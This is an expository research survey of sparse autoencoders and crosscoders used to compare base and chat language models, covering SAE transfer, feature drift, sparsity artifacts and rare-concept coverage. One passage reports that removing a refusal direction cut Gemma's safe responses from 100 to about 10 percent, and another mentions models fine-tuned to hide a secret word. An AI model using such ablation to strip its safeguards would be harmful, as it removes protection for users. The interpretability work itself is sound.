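An SAE is trained on a language model's activations, which depend on both the text and the model. The term "chat SAE", which covers those that Google DeepMind used to look for harmful intent, can mean that the activations come from a chat model, that the text consists of conversations in a chat format, or both. If a chat SAE has a feature that a base SAE lacks, chat training may have added something to the model, or the conversations may have supplied more examples of something that both models represent.

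Dictionaries trained on base-model and chat-model activations can differ because of the model or because of the text used to collect the activations. Training a dictionary on each combination of model and text separates the two effects. For refusal in Qwen, the text mattered more. A broader question is whether chat training gives a model new features or mostly changes how it uses existing ones.

### Using a base SAE on a chat model

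In 2024, researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. All the SAEs used an L1 penalty and trained on the Pile, so within each pair only the model differed. The researchers then applied each SAE to the other version of its model. For Mistral, they measured the following on text from the Pile, where the loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token:

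| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Explained variance | Original loss | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 1.79 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 1.80 |

The chat model predicted text almost as well with the base SAE as with its own. Compared with setting the activations to zero, which raised the loss to 10.37, both SAEs preserved about 99 percent of the model's performance. The researchers acknowledged that almost any reconstruction looks good by this comparison, because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. The base SAE explained 8 percentage points less of the variance in the chat model's activations than the chat SAE did, even though it used 25 more latents per token.

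On Qwen's chat model, the chat SAE explained more of the variance than the base SAE (76.1 percent compared with 59.2 percent), but the model predicted text better with the base SAE (a loss of 3.23 compared with 3.42).

These figures exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total and were mostly start-of-text markers, other very early tokens and line breaks. Including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model to 32.2 percent for Mistral and to −160 percent for Qwen, which is far worse than always guessing the mean. Training the base SAE on another 5 million activations from Mistral's chat model raised the Mistral figure to 65.4 percent, close to the 69.4 percent for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

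Transfer failed on Gemma even without the large activations. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far below the 12.45 from zeroing the layer. The researchers' explanation is that chat training had changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found a similar pattern when it compared base activations with those of two models fine-tuned, or trained further, on specialized text. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and 0.67 for a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on Python code, and the base SAE worked much better on the Mistral model. The Gemma model had also been through chat training first, so two rounds of training separated it from its base model.

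The 2024 researchers also ran a small test with about 50 instructions. On the replies of Mistral's chat model, the chat SAE explained 54.4 percent of the variance and the base SAE 49.7 percent. This gap of about 5 points is smaller than the chat SAE's drop of about 15 points between the Pile and these replies, so here too the text made more difference than the model the SAE was trained on.

### What average reconstruction can miss

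The Mistral results are good evidence that the two versions have similar activations on most tokens. They say little about whether chat training added a few important features. Suppose that it added a direction that the model uses only at the end of harmful requests, on one token in 2,000, and that this direction accounts for a tenth of the variance there. An SAE that missed it completely would lose

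$$\frac{1}{2000} \times 0.1 = 0.00005$$

of the explained variance, or 0.005 percentage points. The base SAE fell short of the chat SAE by 8.3 points, which leaves room for more than 1,600 such directions. The shortfall could equally come from small shifts in features that both models have, and the average can't distinguish these cases.

The choice of test text makes the problem worse. The main comparison used Pile passages without chat formatting, so features that fire on the control tokens between turns could not appear. Even on chat text, an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss a feature, as the Qwen SAE trained on the Pile did with refusal.

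### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, offer a different explanation of why base SAEs transfer. They argue that fine-tuning mainly recombines existing concepts, so the chat model still uses the base model's features, though in different contexts or at different strengths. They call this change feature drift.

They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$ on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of general text for each SAE. To separate the effects of text and model, they first changed the test text to conversations, then replaced the base model with the chat model. Changing the text increased unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and changing the model increased it by another 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen2.5 models showed little change at either step, which the researchers attribute to the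 amount of conversation in their pre-training data.

To test for drift, they ran the base and chat models on identical tokens and kept those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 12.7 and 17.1 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. Similar activations can't explain good reconstruction on these tokens. The researchers then computed two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{chat} - \hat{h}_{chat} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{chat} - h_{base} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{\lvert F_{base} \cap F_{chat} \rvert}{\lvert F_{base} \cup F_{chat} \rvert}.$$

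ER, the explained ratio, compares the base SAE's average error on the chat activations with the average difference between the two models' activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so on average the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. IR, the intersection ratio, measures the overlap between $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$, the sets of latents that fire on each activation. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two sets shared between about 18 and 67 latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model reaches its different activations by using different features from the same dictionary.

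These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because selecting tokens with large differences makes a low ER likely. For example, two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7 have a squared distance of 0.6. An SAE that left a fifth of the squared length unexplained would have an ER of 0.33, whether or not the missing fifth contained something new. The IR also needs a baseline, because a TopK SAE might select quite different latents for any two activations this far apart, including two from the same model.

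The refusal experiment is more informative because it includes interventions. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B's chat model. They then ran the base SAE on harmful and harmless instructions and picked the latents whose activations rose most on the harmful ones. They fitted a nonnegative combination of those latents' decoder directions to the refusal direction, once with latents chosen from the chat model's activations and once with latents chosen from the base model's.

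With 64 latents, the direction built from the chat selection had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the direction built from the base selection. Only five latents appeared in both selections. Removing the chat-selected direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the base-selected direction reduced it only to about 70 percent. Adding the chat-selected direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with less than 5 percent for the base-selected direction.

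This is good evidence that latents learned from a base model can capture a working part of the chat model's refusal mechanism, but chat training could still have added something new to it. A cosine of 0.51 corresponds to only 26 percent of the direction's squared length, and an added component could be part of the other 74 percent. Some latents may also differ between the models because of the prompt format, since the chat model received instructions in its chat template and the base model received them in plain text followed by a line break.

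### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids having to choose which model's dictionary to use. Anthropic researchers introduced this relative of the SAE in 2024, and it learns a single dictionary from both models at once. Each latent reads the two models' activations on the same text and has one activation $f_j$, but it has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}.$$

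If a latent is useful only for reconstructing the chat model, its base decoder direction should shrink toward zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by the relative length of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert)}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means that the directions have equal length, and 1 means that the latent writes nothing to the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call latents with a value of at least 0.9 "chat-only". Earlier work had taken these to be concepts that chat training introduced. Minder and colleagues found that many of them were products of the L1 penalty, which in a crosscoder is

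$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert \right).$$

The penalty can make a concept that both models represent look specific to the chat model in two ways. One, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, is the ordinary shrinkage of L1 SAEs applied to each model separately. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each, as in the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.2$. The chat contribution becomes 0.9 and the base contribution becomes zero, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model weakly represents the concept.

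An ordinary L1 SAE trained on the concatenated base and chat activations would be less prone than the crosscoder to remove a weak base direction. The SAE penalizes the length of the joined decoder direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{base} \rVert^2 + \lVert d^{chat} \rVert^2}$, while the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths. If the chat direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the crosscoder's penalty but only about 0.005 to the SAE's.

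The other artifact, latent decoupling, occurs because the L1 penalty doesn't distinguish one shared latent from a pair of separate ones. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1. The crosscoder can reconstruct it in two ways:

| | One shared latent | Two separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the base model | Shared latent | "Base-only" latent |
| Writes to the chat model | Shared latent | "Chat-only" latent |
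| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum in the L1 penalty | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

The pair can even have an advantage when the models represent the concept in partly different contexts. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for the contexts the models share and one for each model's own. The pair covers all of these contexts with two latents and the same L1 penalty, which saves space in the dictionary. BatchTopK counts active latents, so it favors a single latent wherever both models represent the concept.

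### A test for false chat-only latents

A decoder direction of length zero shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use the latent to reconstruct the base model. To find out whether the concept is nevertheless present there, Minder and colleagues search for the multiple of the latent's chat direction that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

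They compute $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{base}}{\beta_j^{chat}}.$$

In a simple case where the latent is on or off, $\beta_j$ is the concept's strength in that model times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

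To identify which artifact is responsible, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the base activation's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. The concept remains in the error if shrinkage removed the base direction, whereas other latents have already put it into the reconstruction if decoupling occurred. They call a latent chat-specific only if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

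They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The training text was a mixture of web pages and conversations. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs, two of which involved narrower fine-tuning. The table counts the latents that appear specific to the fine-tuned model, with the percentage that the scaling test identified as false in parentheses:

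| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

This is the clearest case of a sparsity penalty changing a conclusion about fine-tuning. From the L1 crosscoder, you would conclude that chat training gave Gemma more than 3,000 new concepts and that medical training added another 246. You would also conclude that chat training removed many concepts, because 1,437 latents appeared to exist only in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only five such latents. The models and L0 were almost the same in each comparison, so the sparsity rule probably caused the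 difference.

The L1 crosscoder was also worse at finding features that really were specific to the chat model. In Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders, 13 latents in the L1 version had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK version. An L1 crosscoder that another team trained on the same models showed similar artifacts, so the artifacts weren't limited to one training run.

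The difference also showed up in the model's behavior. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ in each crosscoder, added the chat contributions of half of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50 percent of the gap, and the lower half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most specific to the chat model did no better than the others. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents with the scaling test instead, the best half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but its decoder lengths identified them poorly.

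Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. Several concerned refusal. One of these fired on requests for harmful instructions, and another on stereotypes about groups of people. Adding the first latent to the question "How do I make cheese?" made the model say it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home, although it went on to give some general information. Other latents responded to false statements by the user or to requests for a summary. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the control tokens of the chat template. The main transfer tests on the Pile left these tokens out.

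### The bias of BatchTopK

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and a chat-specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The shared latent is selected first because its total benefit is larger, at 1.2. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more truly chat-specific ones.

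This bias could explain the zeros for medical and reasoning training. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. A design that reserves part of the dictionary for each model found more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also produced more false positives.

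Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models with narrow fine-tuning, including models trained to believe false facts or to hide a secret word. Their crosscoder has an extra loss term that makes it predict the difference between the two models' activations from latents that aren't designated as shared:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (h^{ft} - h^{base}) - (W^{ft} - W^{base}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_{\Delta} \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2.$$

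Here $h^{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation, $W^{ft}$ and $W^{base}$ are the two decoders, $z_{\Delta}$ contains the activations of the non-shared latents, and the zero masks the shared latents. In every setting, this crosscoder found latents whose directions changed the trained behavior when added or subtracted. Existing crosscoders didn't find latents with comparable effects, even though their explained variance was usually within 1 or 2 points of the new design's. A crosscoder can therefore reconstruct both models' activations well and still miss the feature that fine-tuning was meant to instill.

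These designs are useful for finding differences, but they can't show how many new features fine-tuning adds. Jiralerspong and Bricken fix the number of exclusive latents in advance, so these latents would exist even if the two models were identical.

### Reuse or addition

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method can detect. Suppose both models have a direction for apology, and chat training teaches the model to use it just before refusing a request. In a base SAE, the apology latent starts firing in a new context, which Galichin and colleagues would call drift. A crosscoder's shared latent can't represent this change because it has one activation for both models, so firing in the new context would also add the apology direction to the base model's reconstruction. The crosscoder needs another latent for that context, and this latent would pass the scaling test because the base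 model doesn't use the direction on those tokens. The base SAE therefore shows reuse of an existing latent, while the crosscoder shows a chat-specific feature for the same change.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new concepts from existing ones that fire in new contexts. They found direct signs of such reuse in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only latents had nearly the same direction, with cosines above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts.

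A base SAE has the opposite limitation, because its dictionary is fixed before it is applied to the chat model. If chat training adds a new direction, the SAE can only describe it as a combination of old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error. Whatever it reconstructs will always look like reuse. Galichin and colleagues' results are therefore much stronger evidence that chat training reuses many features than that it adds none.

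Latent counts also suggest that the chat model reuses base-model features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, about 85 percent of latents were shared, meaning their decoder vectors had similar lengths in both models, and only 0.2 percent were chat-only. The bias toward shared latents probably inflates this difference. Vectors of similar length can also point in different directions, and only 61 percent of the shared latents had base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

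A small number of latents can still have a large effect. One half of the top-ranked BatchTopK latents, about 2 percent of the dictionary, closed 50 percent of the gap at the start of replies. Over full replies, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did, so counting latents misses much of what chat training changed.

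A more direct test would compare the directions of the chat-only latents with those in several SAEs trained on the base model's activations for chat text. If a chat-only direction matched one in those SAEs, the base model probably already used it, and the chat model uses it in a new way. The lack of a match would suggest that chat training added the direction, but only if ordinary base-model features reappeared across the same SAEs much more often than the chat-only directions did.

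## Why rare concepts lose their place in a dictionary

Even when chat training adds a direction for a concept to a model, an SAE may have no latent for it if the concept is rare. A concept can be rare because it seldom appears in the text, because it seldom shows up in the model's behavior or, loosely, because it contributes little to the activations. Different design choices penalize each kind of rarity.

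### Rare in the text, rare in behavior, or weak

A little-known chemical element might come up once in ten million tokens of web text. A dictionary is less likely to learn a latent for such a rare concept if it is small or trained only briefly, because latents and training examples are limited. The sparsity penalty alone doesn't disfavor rare concepts. A latent that fires only when the concept is present incurs the penalty and reduces reconstruction error on the same tokens, so whether it lowers the total loss doesn't depend on how many such tokens there are.

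A concept can also be common in the text but rare in the model's behavior, as refusal probably was for the Qwen SAE trained on the Pile. Whether the SAE learns such a concept depends mainly on which model, chat format and kind of conversation its training activations come from. Adding more text about the concept won't help unless that text also makes the model produce the behavior.

Other concepts are common but weak, and for these the sparsity rule matters most. Suppose a concept has a perpendicular direction of its own and strength $a$. Wherever it is present, a dedicated latent lowers the loss by

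$$g = \begin{cases} (a - \lambda/2)^2 & \text{with an L1 penalty, if } a > \lambda/2, \\ a^2 - \lambda & \text{with an L0 penalty, if } a > \sqrt{\lambda}, \\ a^2 & \text{with TopK, if it is among the } k \text{ strongest,} \end{cases}$$

and by nothing otherwise. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of strength 0.1 gains nothing from a latent, no matter how common it is. Strength also counts for more than frequency because it is squared. Even with no penalty, a concept with a tenth of another's strength has to occur 100 times as often to lower the average loss by the same amount.

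### The competition for a latent

As in the earlier comparison of chat and web text, a latent's value is roughly $pg$, the share of tokens on which it fires times the error it removes there. A latent for a rare concept may have to compete with one that splits a common feature into two more specific versions:

| Possible latent | Share of tokens | Error removed each time | Value per token |
|---|---|---|---|
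| Rare concept | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Split of a common feature | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Rare concept, oversampled tenfold | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The split is the better option in the original corpus, even though the rare latent removes 200 times as much error whenever it fires. Making the rare concept more than five times as common makes the rare latent the better option.

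More text from the same corpus leaves both values unchanged but provides more examples to learn from. The 400 million tokens used for each of the main Qwen SAEs would contain about 400 examples of a one-in-a-million concept.

This calculation treats the error that each latent removes as fixed, but it depends on the rest of the dictionary. If existing latents already describe most of a rare concept in combination, a dedicated latent removes little additional error. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best use for every latent, but a latent usually has to fire on a concept before it can learn to represent it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a concept that occurs once per million tokens appears in only about one batch in 244.

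Methods for reviving dead latents can add to the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent dead once it hadn't fired for roughly 164,000 tokens. If a concept occurs at random, on average once per million tokens, a latent that responds perfectly to it has about an 85 percent chance of not firing in any given stretch of that length. Training would then treat the latent as dead and push it toward whatever errors the active latents were leaving. With the cutoff of 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues typically used, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the choice of cutoff can affect which rare concepts keep their latents.

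### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of how a concept's frequency matters. They trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary contained a concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude labeled these latents, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

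Claude could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Chemical elements almost always had latents if they came up often in the text, but not if they came up rarely or never.

Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was similar for all four kinds. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents:

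| Latents | Dead | Live latents | 1 divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide therefore lowered the threshold only about elevenfold, because so many of the added latents were dead.

The researchers speculate that the trend may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ live latents covers concepts in order of frequency, the rarest one it covers will have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which matches the measured trend.

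By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The team also points out that if every feature requires a fixed number of examples, training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute.

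That is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries. A shortage of latents also can't fully explain why rare concepts are missing, because the largest SAE had about 22 million dead latents while many London boroughs had no latent of their own. With perfect allocation, some of those dead latents would have represented boroughs. Gao and colleagues kept all but 7 percent of 16 million latents alive on GPT-4, so better training might lower the threshold without a wider dictionary.

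Some of the latents counted as dead may also have fired only rarely. The team counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would be counted as dead about 43 percent of the time.

It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the SAEs' training data or Claude's. The two were very similar, so an element rarely mentioned in one was rarely mentioned in the other. Claude may represent such an element weakly or not at all, in which case no SAE could find it. But Claude could list every borough, including those without latents in the dictionary, so at least some of the missing concepts were present in Claude.

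The test also covers only concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and the researchers counted how often each name occurred. It is harder to say how often a model represents deception or is about to refuse, so you can't directly infer the dictionary size that such a concept would need. A missing latent also doesn't imply that the information is missing. The researchers give the example of New York City, which could be specified by two latents together, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State.

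When a dictionary gets wider, some of the extra latents split concepts it already covered, and others cover rarer ones. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In the same part of the dictionary, the two larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no equivalent in the smallest.

### Later evidence on frequency

Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial data support the general relationship, since common concepts got more than their proportional share of latents. Evidence from real models is less complete. Klotz and colleagues describe a bird attribute, purple underparts, that was so rare in their photographs that the SAE apparently had no dedicated latent for it. None of the four images retrieved with the matched latents showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute the failure to rarity, but one example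 can't rule out other explanations, such as purple being hard to distinguish from similar colors.

Rarity doesn't seem to make every problem worse. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compared the frequency and absorption rate of 26 first-letter features in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B. If anything, the more common letters had more absorption, with a rank correlation of 0.40 ($p = 0.041$), although the ordinary correlation of 0.30 wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1. This SAE had an extra training term designed to reduce absorption, so the result may not hold for ordinary SAEs. Even the rarest letters begin far more than one word in a million, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that are barely common enough for a dictionary to include.

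Standard benchmarks may not show when an SAE has lost rare concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, one-latent probing was about as accurate after 5 million training activations as after 500 million, and sometimes more accurate. But benchmarks of this kind test properties such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a document, and a small sample of text can contain many thousands of examples of each. An SAE could do equally well on these tests after losing every concept that occurs once in a million tokens.

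### Specialized SAEs

Instead of widening a dictionary until it reaches a rare concept, researchers can change the text so that the concept is no longer rare. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, do this with specialized SAEs, which they make in three steps:

1. Collect a small set of seed examples from the subject of interest.
2. Use them to retrieve similar passages from a large general corpus.
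3. Continue training an existing general SAE on those passages.

To train a physics SAE on Gemma 2B, one study expanded 9,200 tokens of seed text into 13.9 million tokens by searching OpenWebText. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained for 1,000 steps. Searching by meaning found better training text than searching by keyword, particularly when the SAE was tested on physics questions in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved results on similar text but worsened them on those questions.

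To test for rare concepts, the team listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted in the model's output and checked which tokens appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than a version further trained on general text. Both had an L0 of about 100 and both had extra training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the text fairly well. But it is only indirect evidence about concepts, because the lists for all 16,384 latents have more than 160,000 places, and a token can appear on one even if no latent represents its meaning.

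Muhamed and colleagues also used specialized SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier built on Pythia-70M. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for the use of gender, then measured accuracy on the combination of gender and profession, out of four, where it was lowest. This accuracy was 24.4 percent before the removal and 91.9 percent when the classifier was trained on balanced data.

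| SAEs used | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain of 12.5 points at full width shrinks to half a point if you also retrain the classifier, which takes little compute. Much more of the gain remains after retraining for the small dictionaries, as you would expect if specialized text matters most when latents are scarce. But gender is not a rare concept in web text, so this experiment tests whether specialized SAEs are useful, not whether they recover rare concepts. The method also used labels from balanced data to choose which latents to remove, so it might do less well where no such labels exist.

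Specialized SAEs take little compute to train. The experiments on data selection took under 12 hours on four graphics processors, although searching a large corpus by meaning requires additional compute. The method requires knowing the subject but not having a label for the exact concept. Five short biographies were enough to retrieve the text for the gender experiment, but the team warns that unrepresentative seed examples can bias the SAE or leave out relevant concepts.

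### Changing the loss instead of the text

Within a specialized corpus, the most common concepts still have the advantage. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over a batch of $N$ tokens with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t \ell_i}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $t$ sets the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose that 999 tokens each have a loss of 1 and another token has a loss of 10. In the ordinary average, each token has a weight of 0.1 percent in the gradient. With $t = 1$, the badly reconstructed token has a weight of 89 percent. The researchers used tilts of 500 and a billion, at which the worst token in a batch determines almost the entire update.

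In a small test with 64 latents and TinyStories-1M, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it shifted coverage further toward rare tokens, and the latents' labels were better at predicting when the latents fired than labels from specialized text alone. Many of the latents also became broader. The researchers describe this as a tradeoff between detecting more concepts and controlling each one precisely.

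A tilted loss is attractive for finding unexpected concepts because nobody has to know them beforehand. But it pushes the SAE to fix large errors whatever their cause, so a start-of-text marker with an unusually large activation could dominate a batch just as easily as a rare concept could. It doesn't help with concepts that are weak or absent from the batch. Muhamed and colleagues report that the method takes more computation and can be numerically unstable and slow to converge. They trained SAEs from scratch with it only on the small model because training a large general SAE this way would take a lot of computation.

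### Oversampling a topic

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a mixture that contained extra synthetic text about a hazardous topic. They then trained simple classifiers on the latents' activations to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This oversampling improved the classifiers on every test set except the one called "human".

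That exception matters because the extra SAE text, the classifier's training prompts and the other test sets were all synthetic. The SAE may have learned the topic better, or it may have learned what synthetic prompts about the topic look like. The classifiers did rely partly on such cues. For example, one latent activated on instructions about academic formatting, and the classifier used its activation as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

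A classifier using an SAE trained on a mixture with 90 percent text from the field scored 0.96 on prompts translated into other languages or encodings (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a linear probe on the model's raw activations scored 0.90. The latents did better than raw activations on these unfamiliar formats, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of oversampling. On the "human" set, raw activations did slightly better than the latents of a larger SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The team presents these results as preliminary and calls raw activations a strong baseline.

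Oversampling a topic takes little extra compute if the total amount of text stays the same, but it makes everything outside the topic rarer. Raising a field from 1 percent of a corpus to 10 percent makes its concepts ten times as common and everything else about 9 percent rarer. Raising it to 90 percent makes its concepts 90 times as common but everything else about ten times as rare, so other rare concepts could lose their latents.

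Oversampling a whole topic also doesn't help a rare concept compete with common concepts from the same topic. If the split feature in the earlier example belongs to the same field, tenfold oversampling raises its value to 0.0005 and the rare concept's to 0.0001, so the split feature is still worth more. To reverse the order, you would have to oversample the concept itself, which requires knowing what it is and having examples. If you have labeled examples, you can also train a linear probe and may not need the SAE.

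### Training on a single field

In the medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained from scratch, medical concepts don't compete with other subjects for latents. But the average over medical data still favors common concepts, so the rarest medical ones can end up without latents.

Which concepts are rare also depends on the corpus. About 183,000 of the team's 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, so a concept that is common in clinical notes but seldom appears in exams could be rarer in this corpus than in general medical writing.

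Each training run was short, but every new field needs its own SAE, which may be poor at describing anything else. A specialized SAE that starts from a general one can keep some of the general SAE's features. Both approaches require choosing a field, though not listing its concepts, so they help little if you don't know which field to choose.

### Pooling several dictionaries

Combining SAEs doesn't require choosing a subject. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two ways to do this. In naive bagging, they train several SAEs with different seeds, average the reconstructions and keep all the latents. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, and each learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones. The baseline is a single SAE with the same total number of latents and a similar L0.

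Bagging eight SAEs for Gemma 2 2B explained 97.4 percent of the variance and boosting eight explained 99.5 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the single large SAE. The pooled features were also more repeatable. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, the average maximum cosine between features was 0.63 for bagging, 0.58 for boosting and 0.27 for the large SAE.

Whether bagging can recover a rare concept depends on why the concept was missing. If a latent for it appears under a fraction $q$ of seeds, independently each time, the chance that at least one of $J$ SAEs has it is

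$$1 - (1 - q)^J.$$

Eight SAEs trained with different seeds have an 83 percent chance of finding a feature at least once if it appears under one seed in five, and a 34 percent chance if it appears under one seed in twenty. Raising the chance to 95 percent for the rarer feature would take 59 SAEs. If a concept is too rare to get a latent under any seed, more seeds won't help, because every run uses the same loss and text.

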